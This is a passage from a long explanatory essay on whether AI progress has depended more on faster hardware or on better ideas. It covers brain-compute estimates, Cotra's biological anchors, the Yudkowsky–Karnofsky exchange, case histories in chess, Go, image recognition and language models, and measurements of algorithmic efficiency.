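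Bostrom also counted signals, multiplying 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), by 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detectable above the brain's background noise.

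Bostrom also pointed out that engineers may learn to imitate groups of a thousand neurons efficiently only after they have a working simulation of a whole brain to study. In that case Moravec's lower figure of 10^14 operations per second might be enough for later human-level machines but not for the first.

### Carlsmith's review

The most thorough review of these methods came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed.

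Estimates based on the brain can show how much computing power would be enough for human-level intelligence, but not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, but a better design might need fewer.

Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of signals like Bostrom's. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thought that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would probably not add much. The largest difference from Bostrom is the firing rate, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower. A single biological measurement can therefore change the estimate by a larger factor than supercomputers improve by in several years.

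Carlsmith also reconsidered the retina. Besides detecting edges and motion, it can anticipate movement, adapt to different lighting and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict its output seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's estimate. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence for a higher requirement, partly because the networks may use far more compute than the task requires.

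Physics puts a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP needs at least one erasure, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOPs a second. Carlsmith thought human-level intelligence was unlikely to require more than this kind of limit, though he did not consider the argument conclusive.

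The figure could also be lower. Carlsmith noted that his main method might overstate the capacity of ordinary computers if applied to them. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a huge number of operations, but a program can multiply them directly in one. Programmers could likewise write programs that do directly what the brain's circuits do, but only if they understood what that is. Even at one FLOP for each signal, the lower counts come to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, so 10^14 could be more than enough. A single gaming card sold in 2022 comes close to that speed.

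Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warned that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards lower figures. His stated confidence is still useful because it is specific. If 10^15 FLOP/s is somewhat more likely than not to be enough, a machine of that speed still has a substantial chance of being too slow for a program that works the way the brain does.

### Running a mind and producing one

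All these estimates are for running a mind that already exists. Producing one with today's methods takes far more compute. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the full version of the review, gives an example from image recognition. The program ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much, because training means running the program over and over.

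In 1998, Moravec already expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into every unit. But he still based his date for human-level machines on when a computer could match an adult brain.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on how much computing power it would take to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method is known as "biological anchors" because each estimate starts from a quantity in biology. The research group Epoch AI lists six such estimates.

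The *lifetime anchor* is the amount of computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor was higher, about 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2020.

At the other extreme, the *evolution anchor* is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared, about 10^41 FLOP. It represents the case in which researchers don't know how to design a mind and have to repeat evolution's search to find intelligence.

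For three more anchors, Cotra assumes a neural network that uses about as much compute as the brain, and estimates how much training it needs from how existing networks learn. The anchors differ in how much experience it takes to determine whether a change to the network has helped. As an invented example, if a network uses 10^15 FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10^14 trials, training takes 10^29 FLOP if each trial lasts a second and nearly 10^34 if each lasts a day. Cotra's median estimate for the anchor with the shortest trials was about 10^31 FLOP.

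The *genome anchor* assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has units of information, and its median estimate was about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight, reserved 10% of the total weight for the possibility that they were all too low, and estimated when somebody could afford the compute. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) reported the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

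The estimates span 17 factors of ten, from the simple lifetime calculation to the evolution anchor, a range that accurately reflects how little anyone knew.

### Whether there is a single threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks this whole approach is a mistake. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a partly imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others, argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

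- how much compute is available over time;
- how much people know about intelligence and algorithms over time;
- how much compute it takes to build such an AI at each level of knowledge.

Human-level AI arrives when the computing power available exceeds the computing power required, and the requirement falls as knowledge of how to build AI grows. Forecasters can plot the computing power available, but not the requirement or the growth of knowledge. Studying the brain doesn't help them plot either, because evolution built the brain by methods quite unlike an engineer's.

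Yudkowsky compared predicting human-level AI from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He expected that brains and AI programs use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they know too little about either.

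He was confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A fast chip can do the work of a thousand slow processors one step at a time, but the slow processors can't always speed up a task in which each step depends on the last. This is a good reason to think human-level intelligence could need less compute than the brain uses, though it doesn't show how much less.

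McCarthy claimed that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level intelligence. A PDP-10 ran about 10^6 instructions per second, which is ten million times slower than even the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. He can be right only if the brain wastes computation on that scale, and nobody has shown that it does.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's estimates. Karnofsky treated them as a rough upper limit on how long AI will take. He reasoned that once somebody can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, either that will work or someone will already have found a cheaper way. Better algorithms would only bring the date forward, so they don't undermine the limit.

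Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy method would eventually work, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected that progress from scaling up the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation.

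On that point, the evidence has supported Karnofsky. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that larger training runs kept producing better systems in a mostly predictable way, and that no new approach had made Cotra's framework obsolete. Cotra's median date now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. That partly supports Yudkowsky, who had said that nobody knew how to graph the growth of knowledge.

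In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of compute would let a simple 1960s chatbot like Eliza compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range of compute within which more makes it better, and beyond which the gains shrink sharply. In his view, new algorithms matter mostly because their range extends further. If Xu is right, no amount of compute would let Eliza compete with GPT-3, because Eliza reached the end of its range long ago.

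So some methods have no compute threshold. For the rest, an estimate based on the brain gives only a probability that the hardware is powerful enough.

### Which estimates computers have passed

Yudkowsky's dialogue includes two more estimates for running a mind. Moravec's 1988 book gave 10^13 operations per second, and in 2001 Ray Kurzweil gave 2 × 10^16. Supercomputers have now passed all the main ones:

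| Estimate | Operations per second | A supercomputer that had reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 | ASCI Red, by 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Earth Simulator, by 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, by 2005 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 (more likely than not enough) | 10^15 | Roadrunner, by 2008 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^16 | K computer, by 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2, by 2013 |
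| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | Summit, by 2018 |

AI researchers could rarely use such machines, so the speed of a single chip is often more relevant. In 2020 Carlsmith noted that a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s at the low precision that AI programs use. That is about ten times the speed in Moravec's 1998 estimate and equal to Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, and newer chips are faster.

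Computers are further behind in memory than in speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 10^14 bytes. One H100 might be fast enough to run a human-level program, but it holds only about 80 billion bytes, so storing the program would take about 1,250 of them. The program could need less memory if many synapses hold copies of the same information, but nobody knows how much less.

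Colossus, a data centre that xAI opened in 2024, started with about 100,000 H100 chips. Their combined peak speed is about 10^20 FLOP/s, a thousand times Bostrom's estimate. Reaching 10^21 FLOP/s, the level that Carlsmith thought very likely to be enough, would take about a million H100s.

The training estimates are harder to reach. According to Alexander, GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Epoch AI's data imply that the physical compute available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have passed 10^24 FLOP, the simple version of the lifetime anchor, in about 2022. They would have reached about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026, still only a fiftieth of Cotra's median for that anchor.

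But Cotra's medians were based on the methods of 2020, and better algorithms now get more out of each FLOP. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency. Alexander puts its growth at 10.7-fold a year, which would make the largest runs of 2026 equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. By this measure, the largest runs passed Cotra's lifetime median in about 2025 and are within a factor of a hundred of the shortest neural network anchor. These figures are extrapolated from average growth rates, and the gain in efficiency is less certain than the growth in physical compute.

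Colossus would need about 30 trillion years at its original peak speed to perform the 10^41 FLOP in the evolution anchor. Anyone who blames an AI failure in 2026 on weak hardware therefore has a better case for saying that the training run was too small than that computers are too slow to run a mind.

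## Case histories: which fields waited for faster machines and which for ideas

General-purpose computers became about a hundred thousand times as powerful between 1960 and 1990. If slow machines were the main thing holding AI back, it should have improved enormously over those thirty years. Moravec replied in 1998 that AI researchers never got the faster machines, and that their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS throughout.

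In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed the slow growth before 1990 in the computing power available to each AI program to funding. Alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik had loosened American defence budgets in the 1960s, but after that the money available for each machine shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Many more researchers had computers, but few had a faster one. After 1990 prices had little further to fall, and the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998.

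### Robots, speech and Hanson's objection

Moravec's best evidence came from his own field. In about 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, took five hours to travel 30 metres through an obstacle course. Computing took nearly all of that time, so a machine a thousand times as fast could have done the same calculations in about 18 seconds. The Cart came close to passing the slow-run test that McCarthy had proposed for vision, because the program existed and worked to some extent.

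By the early 1990s, robots with 10 MIPS were mapping corridors as they drove. By 2000, Moravec had a program that used 1,000 MIPS to build detailed three-dimensional maps of a room. But part of that advance came from better methods, because in 1992 his laboratory had found ways to build such maps with a hundredth of the computation. He told Hanson that a hundredfold increase in computing power was worth about seven years of progress, so by his estimate the better methods were also worth about seven years.

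Moravec also expected "universal robots", able to do almost any simple chore, by about 2010. He thought they would need 5,000 MIPS. Ordinary desktop computers passed that speed well before 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot.

Speech recognition shows how faster machines can change the kind of program people write. Sphinx II, a 1992 system from Carnegie Mellon University, combined a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It recognised several thousand words from any English speaker, having learned their sounds from hundreds of hours of recordings. Faster machines also changed programs for reading printed text, which relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS but could learn new typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS.

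Hanson's objection weakens all these examples, because researchers had already judged that these fields lacked computing speed and that others lacked knowledge. The examples can show that faster machines helped these fields, but not how much slow machines held back progress across all fields.

Moravec granted in his reply that intelligence needs terabytes of knowledge as well as speed. Hanson then asked whether AI would keep pace with hardware when it had to acquire that knowledge. Moravec still thought it would under current circumstances, but he conceded that bigger systems would need far more experimenting and data gathering than anyone had yet done.

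Hanson also asked about AI researchers who did have powerful machines, such as the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. Moravec had used one in 1992. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto 4,096 processors but never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer gave 20. His experience is a fair answer to Hanson's question for that machine.

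Another commentator, the physicist Włodzisław Duch, raised the harder case of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which built computers for logical reasoning in the 1980s and measured their speed in logical inferences per second. Duch wrote that "not much came out of it". Moravec answered that researchers still underestimated the importance of scale. He may have been right, but the same answer could be given for any failure on a weak machine.

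The division between fields was also less clear than Hanson suggested. In 1996 a reasoning program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The program ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

### Chess

Chess programs avoided the stall and improved steadily for forty years. Computer companies liked the publicity and lent programmers their fastest machines. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 using Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about three-quarters of the points. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength.

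Ideas may have contributed more than 12%. Later programs had both faster machines and better methods, so the share attributed to machines in this kind of comparison includes gains from any ideas that arrived at the same time. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, the hundred-millionfold growth in computing power explains about 1,600 of the roughly 2,300 points that programs gained, leaving about 700 for everything else.

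Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, credited its success to its chess chips and the way hundreds of them worked in parallel. They also credited a method of searching some lines of play more deeply than others, a complex formula for judging positions, and a database of grandmasters' games.

A few weeks after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy reviewed a book on computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997). He wrote that early programs tried to pick out promising moves, as people do. Because they sometimes discarded good ones, programmers from about 1969 relied on sheer computation instead and let the machine examine every move. *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 survey, reports that the program Cray Blitz made the same switch when it got a supercomputer. McCarthy accepted that this produced better play, but he regretted what researchers had stopped studying. He wrote that geneticists,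 who learned a great deal from fruit flies, would mostly have got very fast flies if they had spent their time breeding them for races.

He also claimed that programs could play champion-level chess with far less computation. He wanted tournaments to give every program the same design of computer and one second a move, so that only better ideas could win. He was right about the computation. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer.

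The selective search that McCarthy missed came back twenty years later, on far more powerful hardware. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. But it judged each position with a large neural network, and the four specialised chips it played on could do nearly 4 × 10^14 simple operations a second, about a hundred times Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. Another 5,000 chips had generated its practice games.

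*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess network, trained on Stockfish's judgements of positions, that plays at grandmaster level against people online without explicit search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that some chess networks learn to look ahead internally. If so, training has produced one of the mechanisms McCarthy wanted people to understand, and nobody had to understand it first.

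Computer chess mostly waited for faster machines. The main ideas behind Deep Blue were old by 1997, though later ideas made it possible to reach the same strength with much less computation.

### Go

A typical chess position offers about 40 moves, while a Go position can offer up to 361. Trying every sequence of moves in Go is hopeless, and programmers couldn't write a good formula for judging a Go position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) goes further, saying that no scientist found successful rules of thumb, so programs had to learn the knowledge.

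People playing Go divide the board into local battles, analyse each one, and then consider how they affect one another. In 1997 McCarthy called this "absolutely necessary for Go", and ten years later he still blamed the lack of it for the "scandalous weakness" of Go programs.

In 2006 programmers introduced another idea, *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates the value of a move by playing out many quick games from it and spends more time on the moves that do well. It let programs play Go on a small board at the level of an advanced amateur. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. One had learned to suggest moves from records of human games, and the other estimated who was winning. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

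DeepMind had tested versions of an earlier AlphaGo with parts missing:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with quick playouts, without either large network | 1,457 |
| Move-suggesting network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts and the move-suggesting network | 2,416 |
| All the parts, on 8 graphics chips | 2,890 |
| All the parts, on 176 graphics chips | 3,140 |

The two networks together added more than 1,400 points to the search, while 22 times as many graphics chips added 250. That favours ideas if one counts only the computing done during a game. But training the networks took about four weeks on 50 graphics chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that chips improved a hundredfold in the twenty years after Deep Blue, so the same training on 50 chips from 1997 would have taken nearly eight years.

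AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned without any human games. It won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 specialised chips to that version's 48. DeepMind also trained four differently designed networks on the same set of games, so the differences in their strength came from design. A newer type of network, in which layers correct the output of earlier layers, added over 600 points. Merging the move-suggesting and position-judging networks into one added about 600 more.

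Search still mattered, since AlphaGo Zero's network was rated about 3,050 by itself and nearly 5,200 with search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller chess project, where the network was rated 1,658 alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

McCarthy was right that Go programs lacked something important, but he seems to have been wrong about what it was. Nobody programmed AlphaGo to divide the board into battles. Its networks did examine small patches of the board and combine the results, which loosely resembles his proposal, and they may have learned something closer to it. A critic in 1997 could reasonably have said that the existing Go programs would not beat champions even on faster computers, but would have been wrong to add that programs must first copy the way people divide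 the board.

### Image recognition

In image recognition, the central idea came long before it succeeded. By the 1980s researchers knew how to train a neural network with several layers by working out how much each adjustable number had contributed to an error and changing that number slightly. They also had *convolutional* networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained one with about 10,000 adjustable numbers to read handwritten postcode digits. It worked well, but most vision researchers spent the next two decades on features they designed by hand.

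The change came in 2012, at an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error meant all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards sold for video games and required roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. On one of Moravec's 1-MIPS machines, the same training would have taken about 16,000 years, even at one operation per instruction.

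The data had not existed in the 1980s either. The photographs came from ImageNet, a dataset that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built by collecting images from the internet and paying tens of thousands of people to label them. Neither faster computers nor a new theory of vision would have produced those labels.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues added two newer ideas: they used a simpler rule for when an artificial neuron responds, which made training several times faster, and they switched off random neurons during training to keep the network from memorising the pictures. These changes helped a great deal, but they improved a method that was already more than twenty years old. Anyone who gave up on neural networks for vision in 1995 because they could handle only small problems judged too early. This is the clearest case here for the hardware argument, provided that "hardware" includes the cameras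 and computer networks that supplied the photographs.

### Language and common sense

The main question in Moravec's exchange with Hanson was whether faster computers could help where knowledge was lacking. The best test is common sense, which includes facts such as that a mother is older than her child. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to record such facts. His staff entered them by hand in a logical notation, and he hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

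In 1986 Lenat thought Cyc might need at least 250,000 rules. Three decades later it had more than 20 million and still had not reached its goal. In 2007 McCarthy, who favoured writing knowledge in logic, described Cyc's collection as "large but spotty". He also wrote that no program yet understood language well enough to learn much by reading.

Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of writing. Nobody enters facts separately. A model predicts better if it has learned what writers take for granted.

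OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion pieces of words. Its developers tested it on Winograd schemas, which are questions designed to require common sense. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, what is too big? GPT-3 got about 88% right, while guessing would get 50%. Some of the questions had appeared in its training text, but leaving those out lowered the score only slightly.

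Ideas were essential to GPT-3. It uses the *transformer*, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time, but a transformer can work on all the words of a training passage at once. This suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, so much of the design's value was that it let people use the hardware they had.

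Knowing how to design GPT-3 would not have been enough to build it in 2007. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the fastest supercomputer of 2007 did about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Even with the full design and exclusive use of that machine, researchers would have needed about twenty years for one training run.

Faster computers would not have saved Cyc, because its progress depended on how fast people could type in knowledge. Its builders were right that their method was short of knowledge, but they didn't foresee that another method could get it from text by using a lot of computation. On this point, Moravec's answer to Hanson looks better now than it did in 1998, although he had expected machines to get their knowledge from robots' experience of the world. However, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that Cyc's explicit reasoning could make language models more trustworthy,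 since people can check each step of it.

### Sutton, Brooks and the choice of examples

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, drew a general rule from histories like these, using chess, Go, speech and vision as his examples. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and pleases them. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method that uses much more computation overtakes theirs. He thought they kept making this mistake because they planned as if computing power would stay the same, when it grows enormously in slightly more time than a research project takes.

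Sutton's rule is mainly about which ideas last, though it is easy to confuse with the hardware argument. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation. He also wrote that the breakthroughs came when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", which McCarthy could have accepted.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successful systems had needed plenty of human ingenuity, and that Sutton had overlooked where people had applied it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and they also choose the design of each network, plan its training and label its examples. Brooks thought built-in knowledge was still missing in places. One network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed limit sign,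 an error he thought no person would make, because people know stop signs are red. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including people's work and electricity.

AlphaZero provides some evidence on this disagreement. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero's designers left that knowledge out, and it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so at least one piece of human knowledge was unnecessary. But AlphaZero kept the convolutional design, which Silver and colleagues thought particularly suitable for Go because the rules of Go are the same all over the board. This supports a weaker form of Brooks's point, that the system still relied on some human knowledge of the problem.

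Neither essay can show how often general methods win, because both men chose examples whose outcomes they already knew. A success can refute the claim that a method will never work, as AlexNet did, but to estimate how often the bitter lesson holds, someone would have to list the methods that looked general in, say, 1990 and check what became of each. That list would include genetic programming, which creates computer programs by combining the most successful ones over many generations. It can use as much computation as anyone has, but it has had no victory comparable to AlphaGo's. Sutton's rule also has no deadline, so its defenders can always say that a general method that hasn't won yet will win later.

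His examples also all had a large supply of practice or data. A program can play as many games of chess or Go as it likes, and the rules determine who won. Vision and speech researchers could use huge numbers of pictures and recordings that people had made and labelled, and language models could learn from text on the internet. A robot learning to tidy a kitchen in 2010 had no such supply, which may be why Moravec's universal robots did not arrive along with the faster computers.

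## Experiments that separate better machines from better methods

In most fields of AI, machines and methods improved together, so the history alone can't show how much each contributed. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI forecasting, made a similar point in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, writing that if compute and researchers' labour rise in perfect step, no one can tell from their records which had the larger effect. Researchers can separate the effects of machines and methods by changing one at a time. They can run an old program and a new one on the same machine, or run one program on an old machine and a new one, and compare the gains.

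### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it combines gains from more compute and from better methods in one unit. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 times the compute of its previous one, using new methods that need a third as much compute for the same result. Effective compute has risen 4 × 3 = 12 times, because the old methods would have needed 12 times the original compute to produce an equally good model.

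Since the two gains multiply, people usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to counting doublings. A fourfold gain is 2 doublings, a threefold gain is about 1.58, and a twelvefold gain is about 3.58. Compute therefore accounts for 2 / 3.58, or about 56%, of the growth, and better methods for the other 44%. These shares apply to effective compute and don't measure growth in a model's abilities, which another doubling might improve a lot or hardly at all.

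Researchers can rarely observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they measure how much models improved, estimate how much of that the extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The remainder also includes the effects of anything else that nobody measured, such as better training data.

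### Old and new chess engines

Chess allows a fairly direct swap because old programs still run. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commissioned such a test and described the results in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. The test compared Fritz, the 1995 World Computer Chess Champion, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. Christiano avoided the newest versions of Stockfish because they contain neural networks, and he wanted to exclude compute used during development.

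A team using the later software could have won the 1995 championship for about one-fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing. Running the old software on later hardware would have cut that spending to far less than a thousandth. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore accounts for at most about 36% of the combined gain.

But Christiano pointed out that software matters far more if the target is the strength of programs in 2015 instead of 1995, since extra compute alone would hardly bring an old program up to that level. Comparing the same two programs can therefore support Moravec or McCarthy, depending on the target level of play.

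Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, explained why. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more compute to keep gaining strength. He sketched a toy formula in which hardware dominates early progress and software dominates later. He said he was guessing at the shape of the curve, but with any curve that flattens like this, the split between hardware and software will depend on the period measured.

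Shulman and Steiner also disagreed about how much credit software deserves for its share. Shulman noted that new algorithms tend not to work well on old hardware, which suggests that programmers spend much of their effort adapting software to the machines they have. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beat older engines with the same resources, except on machines with too little memory to load it. This suggests that chess programmers found real shortcuts, most of which would have worked on much older computers.

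### Measurements from 2013 to 2024

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked beyond chess to areas including Go, physics simulation, scheduling-type problems and programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. She collected decades of published results and compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware. She found that algorithmic gains were "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware progress", as quoted by Hernandez and Brown in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Counted in doublings, hardware therefore accounted for between half and two-thirds of the total improvement.

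Grace thought people should treat these figures as optimistic. Researchers notice problems where progress is fast, progress may be faster on problems that have good measures, and authors have reasons to make their results look impressive. Common sense, the ability AI most lacked in 1976, was not on the list.

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, did a cleaner test on image recognition. They measured how much computation later networks needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computation only 11 times cheaper.

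Ho and colleagues (2024) could not fix the target as precisely in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicted each model's score from its size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) summarizes the result as a gain of more than a factor of 10,000 from algorithms and a factor of about 10 million from physical compute.

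| Comparison | Gain from methods | Gain from hardware | Methods' share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, chess at 1995 strength | 50-fold | over 1,000-fold | at most 36% |
| Grace, six domains | half to all of the hardware gain | varies | 33–50% |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 44-fold | 11-fold | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 22,000-fold | about 10 million-fold | 38% |

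The share for image recognition is high partly because of what was counted as hardware. Hernandez and Brown compared methods with the falling price of computation. Ho and colleagues compared them with all the extra compute that developers used, much of which came from spending more money. Their broader measure fits Moravec's argument better, because he attributed AI's lack of computing power to limited funding as well as limited chips.

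### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed important innovations from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested would add less than another tenfold. The total would be under 100-fold, less than 1% of the supposed gain.

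Gundlach and colleagues found most of the gain by testing at several sizes. Before transformers, the leading language networks were LSTMs. A transformer is only modestly more efficient than an LSTM on small training runs, but its advantage grows with compute. When they extrapolated that trend to the largest runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move from LSTMs to transformers. The extrapolation is long, because nobody has trained an LSTM at anything like the scale of a leading model.

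The effects of better methods and more compute can't be cleanly separated when the gain from the methods grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods seem to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company also tries the new methods with 10^25 FLOP, the old methods could match that smaller model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

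Effective compute rises tenfold whichever change comes first. If the company increases compute first, the extra compute supplies a factor of 3, or 48% of the gain. If it changes its methods first, they supply a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of 4, or 60%, for the extra compute. Both orders are valid, because a factor of about 1.3 comes from having both changes at once, and there is no arithmetical way to assign it to either one.

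*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes this to an extreme. The usual model multiplies algorithm quality by training compute. In the alternative model, capability is in effect limited by whichever of the two is further behind. A billion times more compute then achieves nothing if algorithms are behind, which is what McCarthy feared in 1976. Moravec might have said that a brilliant idea also achieves nothing until someone has a machine big enough to exploit it. Under this model, the two men disagreed about which shortage AI had at the time, and a percentage averaged over decades would not settle that.

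Real progress lies somewhere between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from many of the smaller innovations depended little on scale. They also stress that the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Today's methods look thousands of times better than an LSTM at large scale, but the improvement looks much smaller when they are compared with an early transformer.

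Their result also bears on McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for human-level intelligence. By Carlsmith's figures, better programs would have to make up for at least a ten-million-fold shortfall in speed. McCarthy's defenders can't simply cite the 22,000-fold gain in eleven years, because he needed gains that work on very small machines, and at small scale Gundlach and colleagues found less than a 100-fold gain. This doesn't refute McCarthy, because they measured the computation used in training, while he was writing about running a finished program.

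### Small models, fixed machines and better data

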